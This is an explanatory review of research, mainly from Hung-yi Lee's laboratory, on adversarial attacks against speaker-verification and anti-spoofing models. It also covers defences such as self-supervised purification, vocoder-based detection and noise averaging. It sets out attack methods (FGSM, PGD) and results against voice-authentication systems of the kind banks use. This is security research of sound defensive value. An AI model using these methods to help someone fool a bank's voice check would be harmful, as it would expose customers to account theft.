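# Hung-yi Lee's research on adversarial attacks and spoofing in speaker verification, 2019–2022

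## What did the group attack in 2019, and how badly did the anti-spoofing models fail?

Speaker verification means deciding from a recording whether a speaker is who they claim to be. Banks use it to let customers into their accounts by phone or app, and some phones and voice assistants use it to recognise their owners. Between 2019 and 2022, Hung-yi Lee's speech laboratory at National Taiwan University studied how attackers fool such systems and how to protect them, working with Helen Meng's laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and other partners. Haibin Wu, a doctoral student, did much of the work and described it in a 2023 thesis advised by Lee, *Improving the robustness of automatic speaker verification against spoofing attacks*.

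Liu, Wu and colleagues' *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of Automatic Speaker Verification* (2019) targeted the anti-spoofing model, a classifier that works alongside the speaker verification system and separates genuine speech from fakes. Its first author, Songxiang Liu, did a doctorate in Meng's laboratory in Hong Kong and was not formally Lee's student. The paper came out of a visit of several months that Liu made to Lee's laboratory in the summer of 2019 to work on this topic, with Lee as adviser, according to Liu's own web page.

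### Speaker verification and spoofing

A speaker enrols by giving the system a few voice samples. The system turns each recording into acoustic features, usually a table of how much energy the sound has at each frequency in each short slice of time. A neural network condenses the table into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for recordings of the same voice and different for different voices. When somebody later claims to be the enrolled speaker, the system computes an embedding of the new recording and accepts the claim if its similarity score with the stored embedding is above a threshold. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes most modern systems in roughly these terms.

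The similarity score measures whose voice a recording resembles, but not whether a living person has just spoken. An attacker can therefore spoof the system by replaying an old recording of the victim, generating new sentences in the victim's voice with text-to-speech software, or using voice conversion to make someone else's speech sound like the victim's. An anti-spoofing model, also called a countermeasure, is meant to detect these attacks. A combined system accepts a recording only if it passes both the similarity check and the anti-spoofing check.

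Researchers compare anti-spoofing models mainly through ASVspoof, a series of public challenges with shared data. The 2019 edition drew 63 teams and was the first to cover replayed, synthetic and converted speech together (organisers' report, *ASVspoof 2019*, Todisco, Wang and colleagues, 2019). In its logical-access track, the attacker feeds synthetic or converted speech straight into the system, as a remote user might, and the defender controls no microphone. The physical-access track covers speech replayed into a fixed microphone, such as one used for a voice check at the door of a goods warehouse (database paper, *ASVspoof 2019*, 2019).

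The logical-access data contain fake speech from 17 generators. Teams could train and tune their models on fakes from six of them. The final evaluation used two of those six and eleven that no team had seen, so a model that had only memorised the quirks of its training fakes would do badly.

### What an equal error rate means

The speaker verifier and the anti-spoofing model each compare a score to a threshold, and each can make two kinds of error. Suppose an anti-spoofing model scores 1,000 genuine and 1,000 spoofed recordings, with high scores meaning "genuine". At a lenient threshold, it rejects 10 genuine recordings, a false rejection rate of 1%, and accepts 90 spoofed ones, a false acceptance rate of 9%. A stricter threshold accepts fewer spoofed recordings but rejects more genuine ones. The equal error rate (EER) is the value at which the two rates match, so if the model makes 40 errors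 of each kind at that threshold, its EER is 4%. A lower EER is better. On the logical-access track, the winning team reached 0.22%, while many entries were between 5% and 10%.

An EER of 50% means that the scores carry no useful information at the EER threshold. Above 50%, fakes tend to score higher than genuine speech, so reversing the model's decisions would make it more accurate. One entry in the challenge had an EER of 92.36%. Reversing its decisions would have lowered that to 7.64%, slightly better than the stronger of the organisers' two baselines. Changing the threshold can't fix such a model, because it lowers one error rate only by raising the other, and the larger of the two never falls below the EER.

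The same thing can happen to the speaker verifier. Todisco and colleagues ran a standard one on the logical-access data and measured an EER of 2.48% when the impostors were other people. The EER rose to almost 65% against one of the speech generators, because the fakes scored higher than the real speakers. Such a system therefore depends heavily on the anti-spoofing model used with it.

### How the attack works

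An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model decide wrongly while people notice little or no difference. Attackers compute the alteration with a method adapted from neural network training. During training, software calculates how the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, depends on each of the model's internal weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the same kind of calculation on each value of the input to find changes that increase the loss. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed to any single value.

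Liu and colleagues used two textbook methods, both of which came from work on image recognition. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the table of features, y its correct label, L the loss, and ∇ₓ L the slope of the loss with respect to each value in the table. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every value with a nonzero slope moves up or down by exactly ε. The method takes little computation, but it uses the slope at the starting point for the whole step. In a neural network the slope changes along the way, so a long step can overshoot.

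Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and measures the slope afresh before each:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₖ, y)))

The step size α is a fraction of the budget ε. With ε = 1 and ten steps, Liu and colleagues set α to 0.1. The clip operation keeps every value within ε of the original. They ran the procedure from five random starting points within the budget and kept the result with the highest loss, because a single run can get stuck at a point where every small change weakens the attack, even if a better solution exists further away.

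The anti-spoofing models' input features were the logarithms of the power at each frequency and moment. Adding a fixed amount to a logarithm multiplies the underlying quantity, so ε here limits the factor by which the attacker may raise or lower the power at each point. In later studies that change waveform samples directly, ε limits a different quantity, so the values aren't comparable.

### The 2019 experiment

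Few of the leading teams in the challenge had published full descriptions of their systems, so Liu and colleagues had a limited choice of targets. They rebuilt two designs. One was a light convolutional neural network (LCNN) from the team with the best single model on the logical-access track. Each of its layers computes outputs in pairs and passes on only the larger of each pair. They trained it in two sizes, LCNN-big with 10 million parameters and LCNN-small with about half a million. The other was a squeeze-and-excitation network (SENet), which learns to strengthen or weaken whole groups of features depending on the input. Their version, SENet12, had about as many parameters as LCNN-small.

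These models performed respectably. On the evaluation data, LCNN-big had an EER of 3.875%, comparable with that of the published original, and the two smaller models had EERs just above 6%. All three had EERs close to zero on the development data, which contained only kinds of spoofed speech the models had seen in training.

The white-box attack, in which the attacker knows everything about the target model, gave the following equal error rates, in per cent:

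| Model | No attack | FGSM, ε=0.1 | PGD, ε=0.1 | FGSM, ε=1 | PGD, ε=1 | FGSM, ε=5 | PGD, ε=5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN-big | 3.9 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 36.5 | 54.4 | 48.5 | 93.1 |
| LCNN-small | 6.2 | 7.6 | 17.4 | 34.7 | 73.6 | 48.4 | 89.8 |
| SENet12 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 13.9 | 24.9 | 62.7 | 51.6 | 87.2 |

At the smallest perturbation budget, the attacks do modest damage, and LCNN-big holds up best. At ε = 1, PGD pushes the error rates of all three models past 50%, and at ε = 5 nearly all their decisions are wrong. FGSM never raises the error rates much above 50%. It can remove the information in the scores, but reversing them takes PGD's repeated small steps.

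These figures may overstate what a single attacker could gain against a system in use. The attack formula pushes any recording away from its correct label, and Liu and colleagues do not say that they applied it only to the fakes. If they also perturbed the genuine recordings, part of the rise in EER comes from real speakers whom the attack made to look fake, and an impostor has no control over other people's recordings. The table would still show that the models are fragile.

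The black-box results matter more in practice because an attacker rarely has access to the target model. In these tests, the attacker computes adversarial examples on a substitute model and uses them against the target. Liu and colleagues tried every pairing of their three models, and the examples transferred in all of them. Examples from LCNN-big did more harm to the two small models than the small models' examples did to LCNN-big. LCNN-big's examples also hurt LCNN-small more than SENet12, which suggests that perturbations transfer more easily between similar architectures. Both patterns are plausible, but they rest on three models, only one of them large. All three also used the same training data and features, so the attacker had a better substitute than an outsider usually would.

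A perturbation counts as adversarial only if people can't hear it. The group took 50 perturbed spectra from the strongest attack on LCNN-big (PGD at ε = 5) and turned them back into sound, using the phase of the original recordings. Five listeners heard the original and altered versions, along with a copy of one of them, and had to say which version the copy matched. They were right 48.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If every listener judged every pair, that is 121 correct answers out of 250. That sample is large enough to rule out an obvious difference, but not a faint one that listeners detect slightly more often than chance.

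The experiment left out much of what a real attack involves. Liu and colleagues computed their changes on spectral features and produced the waveform afterwards. In *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures*, Kassis and Hengartner (2021) reported that examples from this kind of attack were not effective in practical settings. They also objected that earlier studies had ignored the speaker verifier used alongside the anti-spoofing model. This second point seems easy to overlook in the 2019 design, where nobody checked whether an altered fake still passed as the victim's voice.

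*Correction: the last sentence of the paragraph above is garbled. It should read: "The second point applies to the 2019 design, since Liu and colleagues report no test of whether an altered fake still passed as the victim's voice."*

In the 2019 experiments, no sound passed through a loudspeaker, a room or a microphone. That fits the logical-access track, where the attacker submits audio directly, but it doesn't test whether the attack would work through a door-mounted microphone. Kamel and colleagues, whose survey covers papers up to March 2026, conclude that adversarial perturbations work well for an attacker with full access to the model but often fail when played over the air.

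### Later attacks and newer models

Liu and colleagues described their paper as the first to test anti-spoofing models against white-box and black-box adversarial attacks, and Wu makes the same claim in the thesis. Das, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *The Attacker's Perspective on Automatic Speaker Verification*, found little other work of the kind. They cite earlier researchers who had trained speech synthesisers to get past an anti-spoofing model, so the idea of optimising against the detector was not new. Their summary table makes the 2019 attack look mild because it gives the result for FGSM at ε = 0.1, the weakest setting that Liu and colleagues tried on LCNN-big, which raised the EER from 3.87% to 4.69%.

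Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020) did similar work in *Black-Box Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures Using Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, focusing on attacks that transfer between models. They attacked each of four anti-spoofing networks with examples computed on the other three together. Their way of combining the three raised the attack's success rate by 4–30%, depending on the target, relative to an existing method of combining models. Those percentages don't show how often either attack succeeds. Still, the study supports the 2019 finding with a different set of models, and it suggests that an attacker with several substitutes depends less on any one of them resembling the target.

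Anti-spoofing models have since become much better at detecting ordinary fakes. In *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kayhan and Yan (2026) tested three detectors that came after the 2019 attack (AASIST, RawGAT-ST and Res-TSSDNet) on data from the same logical-access track. Without an attack, their EERs were between 1.2% and 2.2%. Under three white-box attacks, with no added defence, the EERs rose to between 20.7% and 61.9%. The attacks perturbed only the fakes and changed the waveform directly, which addresses two of the doubts about the 2019 experiment.

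It also exposes a weakness in the EER as a measure of such attacks. Against RawGAT-ST, one method got 97.9% of the fakes past the detector's existing threshold, yet the EER was only 20.7%. The EER is calculated as if the defender could choose a new threshold after seeing the attack, but a bank that had already fixed its threshold would have let in nearly all the fakes. The method looks for the smallest change that fools the detector, so many of its fakes probably scored only slightly above the old threshold, and a stricter one would have caught them.

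Attacks that are not tailored to each recording have had more mixed results. *Malafide* (Panariello, Ge and colleagues, 2023) introduced a short audio filter that an attacker tunes once for a type of fake and then applies to any recording of that type. The filter worsened the measured performance of anti-spoofing models by an order of magnitude, even in the black-box setting. Combined systems resisted it better when their anti-spoofing part used a self-supervised speech model, a network trained on large amounts of unlabelled speech. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the next edition of the challenge, which included adversarial attacks for the first time. A second paper titled *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports on the entries of 53 teams. Many did well overall, but performance fell under adversarial attacks and neural audio compression.

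Some recent detectors catch almost all the fakes made with those filters. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports that its developers' commercial model catches at least 99.9% of the fakes from each of the challenge's two adversarial filters. However, the challenge's attackers had tuned their fakes against stand-in detectors, not against this model, which appeared two years later. The result is good evidence about known filters, but it doesn't show how the model would fare against the kind of white-box attack that Kayhan and Yan ran.

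Formal guarantees could in principle settle such questions, but Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026) note in *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* that most anti-spoofing models have none and remain vulnerable to adversarial manipulation. Their method puts an upper limit on the probability that a model errs when the settings of a signal transformation or the output of a speech generator vary at random. That limit does not cover perturbations that an attacker computes to do the most harm.

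## Can the perturbation be removed before the system decides?

Adversarial perturbations are small and precisely computed, so a modest change to the recording may spoil them. Purification therefore processes every incoming recording before the model scores it, to weaken any perturbation while leaving the speech usable. The defender doesn't need to know which attack to expect. Lee's group started with simple filters, then turned to self-supervised speech models.

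### Filters and adversarial training

In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of ASV*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2020) tried two ways of protecting anti-spoofing models from the kind of attack the group had published in 2019. One, filtering, slides a small window over the spectrogram (a table of energy by time and frequency) and replaces the value at the window's centre with the mean, the median or a weighted average of the values around it. Averaging cancels part of the perturbation where it pushes neighbouring values in opposite directions.

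The other defense was adversarial training, which changes the model, not the recording. After ordinary training, the software computes adversarial examples against the current model, labels them correctly, trains the model on them and repeats the process.

The targets were SENet, which also appeared in the 2019 work, and a network modelled on VGG, an image-recognition design. A ten-step PGD attack with a budget of ε = 5 cut SENet's accuracy from 99.97% to 48.32% and the VGG network's from 99.99% to 37.06%. A mean filter raised them to 82.39% and 93.95%. Adversarial training did better, raising them to 92.40% and 98.60% with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary recordings. Adding a mean filter to the retrained SENet raised its accuracy by about one more percentage point, but adding a Gaussian filter (the weighted average) lowered it by almost nine.

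The test conditions favoured the defence. The retrained models faced the same attack in testing as in training. The test recordings came from the challenge's development data, which was made with the same speech generators as the training data, so the models were not tested on the eleven unseen generators. Wu and colleagues don't say whether they recomputed the attack against the retrained models, and reusing the old examples would have made the test even easier.

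The paper acknowledges that its filter results assume an attacker who doesn't know about the filter. This assumption is important because a mean filter is a weighted sum, so an attacker who knows about it can include it in the gradient calculation and look for a perturbation that survives the averaging.

### Mockingjay: learning to reconstruct hidden speech

Later in 2020, the group replaced the hand-made filter with Mockingjay, a self-supervised model that learns by filling in missing speech (Wu, Liu and Lee, *Defense for Black-box Attacks on Anti-spoofing Models by Self-Supervised Learning*).

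During training, the software selects 15% of the frames (short time slices) in a spectrogram of unlabelled speech, in runs of neighbouring frames. It sets them to zero 80% of the time, replaces them with random frames from elsewhere 10% of the time, and leaves them unchanged the remaining 10%. A 12-layer transformer, a network that can use the whole recording to represent any one frame, is trained to reconstruct the original spectrogram. The training loss is the absolute difference between the reconstruction and the original. The group trained the model on 360 hours of speech.

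The defence needs only the transformer's internal representation of each frame, not the reconstruction. The anti-spoofing model takes this representation as input in place of the spectrogram and learns to separate genuine from fake speech. Wu, Liu and Lee reasoned that a model trained to recover speech from damaged input should treat an adversarial perturbation as more damage. They also expected attacks to transfer poorly because Mockingjay learns to reconstruct speech, while the attacker's substitute model learns to classify it.

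To test this, they computed adversarial examples on an ordinary LCNN and used them to attack SENet, with and without defences, then swapped the two models. They used FGSM and PGD with budgets from 0.1 to 16. When the pre-trained Mockingjay processed the input first, accuracy barely changed at any budget. The three filters helped at small budgets but failed at large ones.

The protection might have come from a mismatch in architecture, since the target now had a large extra network that the attacker's model lacked, and perturbations tend to transfer badly between dissimilar architectures. To check this, the group ran the same test using a Mockingjay with random weights. This version gave LCNN some protection, which faded as the perturbation budget grew, and gave SENet none. These results are good evidence that pre-training matters and that the mismatch can't explain the whole effect.

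As a further control, the group trained the combined network from scratch on the anti-spoofing task, and its accuracy was barely better than guessing. This shows that a network of that size needs pre-training to learn the task from this amount of data. It provides little evidence about robustness, because the model could barely detect fakes even without an attack.

To see what happens inside Mockingjay, the group defined a layerwise noise-to-signal ratio:

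LNSRᵢ = Σₙ ‖ĥᵢⁿ − hᵢⁿ‖₂ / ‖hᵢⁿ‖₂

Here hᵢⁿ is the output of layer i for the n-th original recording, ĥᵢⁿ is the output for its adversarial version, and ‖·‖₂ is the ordinary length of a vector. Layer 0 is the input. The ratio measures how far the attack has moved the representation, relative to the representation's size. It kept falling from layer to layer in the pre-trained model but soon levelled off in the random one. A layer that gave nearly the same output for every recording would also have a low ratio, so a low ratio alone doesn't prove a good defence. But the detector still worked on these outputs, which makes it plausible that the low ratio does reflect a good defence here.

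All of this assumes the attacker doesn't know that the system uses Mockingjay. An attacker who suspected its use could pre-train a similar model on public speech data and build it into the substitute model, but the 2020 experiments don't cover that case.

### A chain of TERA models for speaker verification

Using Mockingjay meant retraining the anti-spoofing model on new inputs. In 2021 the group moved to speaker verification. *Adversarial defense for automatic speaker verification by cascaded self-supervised learning models* describes a defence that needs no retraining. It uses TERA, a successor to Mockingjay that learns to repair missing stretches of time, missing blocks of frequency channels, and altered values.

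This time the defence uses the reconstruction. TERA takes in acoustic features and outputs a cleaned version in the same format, so the speaker verifier can score it as usual. The matching format also lets the defender pass the features through several copies of TERA in sequence, each of which should remove a little more of the perturbation.

The verifier was an r-vector system, which computes speaker embeddings with a residual network. The group tested it on 1,000 comparisons from VoxCeleb1, a collection of short speech clips from YouTube videos. The attack used five steps of the basic iterative method (BIM), essentially PGD without the random starting points, and raised the EER from 8.87% to 66.02%. Ten copies of TERA reduced the EER under attack to 22.94%, but raised the EER on genuine speech from 8.87% to 17.32%. The filters were worse on both counts, with EERs of about 27–30% on genuine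 speech and 29–32% under attack.

The paper then tests an attacker who knows how the defender trained TERA. The attacker trains another TERA model with a different random seed and places it in front of the verifier while computing the perturbation. The resulting examples gave an EER of 54.55% on the unprotected verifier. One copy of the defender's TERA lowered this only to 53.68%, two copies to 47.62% and three to 40.69%.

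So a single copy gave almost no protection against an attacker who had modelled a single copy. The protection came from the extra copies the attacker had left out. The group argues that attackers can't easily learn the length of the chain, and that computing gradients through a long chain takes a lot of memory and time. Those are real obstacles, but the length could leak, and computing gets cheaper. The result doesn't show what would happen if the attacker modelled as many copies as the defender used.

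### What the defence costs when nobody attacks

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) extended this work in the journal paper *Improving the Adversarial Robustness for Speaker Verification by Self-Supervised Learning*, which also uses the changes in score along the chain to detect attacks. They trained seven versions of the reconstruction model, one for each combination of time masking, channel masking and added noise. The version trained with all three gave the best defence. Those trained with only channel masking, or with only channel masking and noise, distorted genuine speech badly, probably because they had not been trained to fill a gap in time from the speech before and after it.

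The paper also replaces the EER under attack with error rates at a fixed threshold, the one that gives the EER on genuine recordings (GenEER). AdvFAR is the share of adversarial non-target trials (comparisons of different speakers) that the system wrongly accepts, and AdvFRR is the share of adversarial target trials (comparisons of the same speaker) that it wrongly rejects. AdvFAR matters when the attacker is an impostor, and AdvFRR when the attacker wants to lock out real customers.

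The group tested the r-vector system and an x-vector system, which uses an older type of embedding network. Under BIM, the results in per cent were:

| System | Defence | AdvFAR | AdvFRR | GenEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r-vector | None | 72.3 | 64.3 | 8.9 |
| r-vector | Mean filter | 29.7 | 29.0 | 27.6 |
| r-vector | Nine copies | 20.8 | 22.7 | 14.6 |
| x-vector | None | 67.3 | 82.3 | 6.6 |
| x-vector | Mean filter | 28.1 | 27.7 | 25.8 |
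| x-vector | Nine copies | 26.2 | 27.1 | 11.3 |

On the x-vector system, the learned defence stops barely more attacks than a mean filter does, but it damages genuine speech much less. It lowers AdvFAR against FGSM and against a method that changes one value at a time, much as it does against BIM.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Wu and colleagues mixed genuine and adversarial recordings in different proportions and counted false rejections on the r-vector system. The unprotected system made fewer of these errors once genuine recordings outnumbered adversarial ones by about eight to one. The rates in the table imply a similar break-even ratio for false acceptances, roughly nine to one. For the filters, the break-even ratio for false rejections was about two to one. Most callers to a bank are presumably genuine, so a bank that installed this defence would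 probably make more errors overall. It might still want the defence, since letting a thief into an account is worse than asking a customer to try again.

The group fine-tuned the verifiers for a few more rounds on a mixture of original and reconstructed speech, which lowered the GenEER with the defence in place to 11.99% for r-vector and 8.29% for x-vector. They report that the defence protected as well as before. Fine-tuning would nearly double the break-even ratios for the r-vector system, but it means retraining the verifiers, which the defence otherwise avoids.

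The paper's strongest attacker knows every parameter of the reconstruction model but computes the attack using only one copy of it, while the defence uses nine. On equal numbers of genuine and adversarial recordings, the defended r-vector system's false acceptance rate rose from 17.75% to 23.14%. After subtracting the errors on genuine speech, AdvFAR is about 32%, up from 21%. The defence still helps a good deal against this attacker, who has again left most of it out of the calculation.

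### Attacking the self-supervised models directly

In *Characterizing the Adversarial Vulnerability of Speech Self-Supervised Learning*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) attacked wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, two widely used self-supervised models whose representations serve as input for many speech tasks. The attacker knew the self-supervised model but not the task or the smaller model built on top of it. The attack altered a recording so that its representation moved as far as possible from the original.

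The attack worked on all nine tasks, though not equally well. On small samples that the systems had handled without error, accuracy at recognising the intent of a spoken command fell from 100% to 55.67% with wav2vec 2.0 and to 69.67% with HuBERT. Speaker verification accuracy fell less, to 91.67% and 88.33% respectively. One likely reason is that making a voice seem less like the speaker's own can cause the system to reject the real speaker, but will seldom make an impostor match a particular person. An attack designed to match a chosen speaker might reduce accuracy more.

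The effect was weaker when the attacker used one model to attack the other. Speaker verification accuracy stayed at about 97% whichever model was attacked, compared with 99% or more under random noise of similar strength. The perturbations may also have been faintly audible, since five listeners matched recordings correctly 58.89% of the time. If each listener judged all 36 pairs, they gave 106 correct answers out of 180, more than guessing would usually produce.

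None of this directly refutes the Mockingjay and TERA results, which involved different models and attackers who did not target the representation itself. But pre-training on masked speech evidently doesn't make a model robust. In the Mockingjay experiment, the protection depended on the attacker not examining the model, and widely shared models are the easiest to examine. Ito and Horiguchi (2023), in *Spoofing Attacker Also Benefits from Self-Supervised Pretrained Model*, note that the 2021 study did not fine-tune its models, and that an attacker can't directly compute the same attack on a model whose weights have since changed. In their own experiments on fake speech that a network had reworked to resemble the real speaker, self-supervised models gave the defender an advantage on phone-quality and compressed audio, but most of it disappeared once the attacker used such models too.

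### Diffusion models and added noise

Later work on purification has mostly moved to diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from data step by step. A defender can add noise to a recording to mask the perturbation, then use the model to clean up the result. Bai, Zhang and Li (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification*, applied this idea to ECAPA-TDNN, a much stronger verifier than the ones Lee's group had used. Its EER was 0.83% on genuine speech and 91.68% under PGD attack. One version of their method, DAP, reduced the EER under attack to 3.34% but raised it on genuine speech to 2.51%.

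They also retrained and retested TERA, and it did badly. With nine copies, the EER was 35.82% on genuine speech and 42.36% under PGD. The attack ran for 50 steps instead of five and the features were more detailed, so this was not a repeat of the original experiment. Still, a defence that makes a good verifier this inaccurate on genuine speech is not much use. Lee's group may have measured a tolerable loss of accuracy partly because their verifiers were already making many errors.

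A far simpler defence in that comparison did about as well as DAP. Adding a little random noise to the waveform gave 2.28% on genuine speech and 3.73% under PGD, though DAP clearly preserved the sound quality better.

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025) returned to masking in *MDD*. Their diffusion model learns to restore spectrograms with missing patches, guided by an automatic transcript of the speech. Masking 10% of the spectrogram worked best overall, cutting the EER under attack from 73.2% to 18.0% but raising it on genuine speech from 1.4% to 4.0%. They also measured an EER of about 31% for DAP even on genuine speech, far from the figures in DAP's own paper. The training data differed, and results like these make it risky to rank purifiers by numbers from separate studies.

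Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, tested whether a diffusion purifier's protection comes from the noise it adds or from its cleaning stage. When they switched off the cleaning stage in AudioPure, an existing purifier, the EER under attack rose from 3.85% to 4.05%, so the added noise seemed to account for almost all of the protection. They then trained a network, PnP, to produce noise suited to each recording. Its main version, PnP-Diff, scales down the recording slightly as it mixes in the noise. PnP-Diff-2 uses stronger noise, and PnP-Gaussian adds the noise without scaling the recording.

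Unlike the other diffusion studies, this one also tests a fully defence-aware attacker, who computes slopes through the purifier and the verifier together. The EERs on ECAPA-TDNN under a 50-step attack, in per cent, were:

| Defence | Genuine speech | Attacker unaware | Attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 69.35 | – |
| Random noise | 2.95 | 3.80 | 41.60 |
| AudioPure | 2.90 | 3.85 | 10.40 |
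| PnP-Gaussian | 4.30 | 6.70 | 53.30 |
| PnP-Diff | 1.75 | 4.45 | 11.15 |
| PnP-Diff-2 | 2.40 | 4.10 | 9.35 |

Random noise and AudioPure perform about the same when the attacker is unaware of the defence. When the attacker knows about it, AudioPure still mostly works, while noise alone mostly fails. This complicates the paper's conclusion that the cleaning stage contributes little, because the stage appears to matter against informed attackers, who are the hardest to defend against. It also casts doubt on every purification result obtained only with unaware attackers, including most of those from Lee's group.

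The remaining 9–11% may be optimistic too. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), a study of image classifiers, notes that the robustness of diffusion models is particularly hard to evaluate because the models are random inside and computing full gradients through them takes so much computation. An attack can fail because the defence is sound or because the attacker's gradients were too noisy to follow. Averaging the gradients over many random draws would help distinguish these cases, but it would take much more computation, and a patient attacker could use the same averaging to strengthen an attack.

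## Can scoring a recording more than once expose or defeat an attack?

Purification uses only the cleaned recording's score, but a defender can also score the original and compare the two. Mild processing should barely change the score of an ordinary recording, because the speaker's voice is still there. It tends to change an adversarial recording's score much more, because that score depends on the perturbation. Lee's group used this difference to detect attacks. In a related defence, they averaged the scores of many slightly altered copies.

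### One trial, scored twice

In an example with invented numbers, a verifier accepts any recording that scores above 0.50 against the customer's enrolled sample. Processing an impostor's ordinary recording shifts its score by 0.02, from 0.20 to 0.22. Adding an adversarial perturbation raises the unprocessed score to 0.75, and processing then lowers it to 0.55.

The score of 0.55 is still above 0.50, so purification fails here and the impostor gets in. But the score has moved by 0.20, ten times as far as before, so the attack fails if the defender rejects every recording whose score moves by more than 0.08.

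Detection also avoids most of the harm that purification does to genuine customers. If a recording passes the check, the verifier uses its original score, so the processing affects a genuine customer only if it triggers a false alarm.

### The spread of scores along a chain

The group's journal paper on self-supervised learning, which tested a chain of reconstruction models as a purifier, also used the chain as a detector. Wu and colleagues scored each recording without processing and after one to nine copies of the model, which gave ten scores. They then measured the spread with a statistical moment:

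mₖ = (1/N) Σₙ (sₙ − s̄)ᵏ

Here sₙ is the n-th score, s̄ is the mean of the scores, and N is 10. With k = 2, mₖ is the ordinary variance, and with k = 3 it also reflects how lopsided the spread is. The detector flags a recording if the absolute value of mₖ exceeds a threshold.

The third and fifth moments worked better than the second and fourth. One likely reason is that an attack leaves the original score far from most of the later ones, which makes the spread lopsided. With the third moment, detection accuracy under BIM was about 79% for the r-vector verifier and 83% for the x-vector verifier, at the threshold where both kinds of detection error were equally frequent. Across all three attack methods, the best moment for each case gave accuracy between 70.6% and 86.4%.

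Wu and colleagues suggest that more effective attacks are easier to detect because they move the score further. Their r-vector results fit this idea, but their x-vector results fit it less well because, with the third moment, the weakest of the three attacks was easier to detect than the second strongest.

An accuracy of 80% is too low for most uses. With the detector in place, the r-vector system rejected 24.24% of genuine customers, up from 8.87%. The share of recordings that it wrongly accepted fell from 39.08% to 10.01%, in a test with equal numbers of genuine and adversarial recordings. The x-vector system had a similar drop in wrong acceptances, but its rejections of genuine customers rose less, from 6.71% to 11.26%.

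### Rebuilding the recording with a vocoder

*Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders* (Wu, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) replaced the chain with a single, better reconstruction. The defender rebuilds every incoming recording with a vocoder, which turns acoustic features back into a waveform. Attackers also use vocoders to make fake speech.

The system reduces the recording to a mel-spectrogram, which spaces the frequencies roughly as people hear them. This discards the phase, the exact alignment of the sound waves. Parallel WaveGAN, a neural vocoder trained on real speech, then generates a new waveform from the mel-spectrogram. The verifier gives the original a score s and the rebuilt version a score s′, and the detector flags the recording if |s − s′| exceeds a threshold.

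To set the threshold, the defender computes |s − s′| for a collection of genuine recordings and picks the value that a chosen share of them, say 1%, exceed. This requires no adversarial examples, so the detector can't become too specialised in one kind of attack. However, the false alarm rate stays at 1% only for speech like that in the collection. A bank that set its threshold on clean recordings might get more false alarms from customers on bad phone lines.

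The group tested the detector on 37,720 trials from VoxCeleb1, with an x-vector verifier that had an EER of 2.88% without an attack. They ran BIM directly on the waveform, with budgets from 5 to 20. These are presumably steps on the 16-bit scale of digital audio, which runs from about −32,800 to 32,800. For comparison, they also rebuilt recordings with Griffin-Lim, an older algorithm that estimates the missing phase by repeated calculation and learns nothing from data. At a 1% false alarm rate, the detectors caught the following percentages of attacks:

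| Method of rebuilding | ε=5 | ε=10 | ε=15 | ε=20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel WaveGAN | 81.60 | 94.76 | 97.56 | 98.92 |
| Parallel WaveGAN, other training data | 70.15 | 88.77 | 94.37 | 97.96 |
| Griffin-Lim, from mel-spectrogram | 56.07 | 75.04 | 82.27 | 87.98 |
| Griffin-Lim, from linear spectrogram | 56.37 | 70.62 | 73.63 | 73.62 |

The vocoder in the first row was trained on VoxCeleb1 speech, excluding the test recordings, and the one in the second row on a separate collection in six languages. Wu and colleagues call their results very close and conclude that the method is more or less independent of the dataset. That seems overstated for small perturbations, since at ε = 5 detection missed about 30% of attacks with the second vocoder and 18% with the first.

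Rebuilding the recording with the vocoder did not protect the verifier on its own. At ε = 10, it lowered the EER under attack from 90.57% to 52.20%, so the verifier was still useless. Griffin-Lim from mel-spectrograms did slightly better, at 49.76%. It was much worse at detection because it disturbs the perturbation about as much as the vocoder does but distorts genuine speech more, which makes the scores of genuine and attacked recordings harder to separate.

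The group also checked whether the detector reacts to any added noise. When they added random noise to recordings instead of an adversarial perturbation, the detector flagged 0.97% of them, almost exactly the false alarm rate for untouched speech. This suggests the detector reacts to the adversarial perturbation's effect on the score.

### What a 1% false alarm rate means

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 recordings, 10 of which are attacks at ε = 5. The vocoder detector catches about 8 of the 10. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 genuine recordings, so only about one in 13 flagged recordings is an attack.

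The bank could choose a stricter threshold. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector catches 68.58% of these attacks, or about 7 of the 10, and flags about 10 genuine recordings. The bank misses one more attack but avoids 90 false alarms. Whether this is better depends on what happens after an alarm. Asking a customer for a password is a small inconvenience, while locking the account is a much larger one.

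### Averaging the scores of noisy copies

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Voting for the right answer*, used repeated scoring to improve the decision without trying to detect the attack. They describe adversarial examples as small blind spots in the space of possible recordings. If a recording falls in a blind spot, most recordings very similar to it should fall outside and get sensible scores.

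The defence makes K copies of the recording and adds different random noise to each. Despite the paper's title, the copies don't cast separate votes for or against the speaker. The system averages their scores with that of the original and compares the result with the usual threshold:

s_vote = (1/(K+1)) Σₖ sₖ, for k from 0 to K

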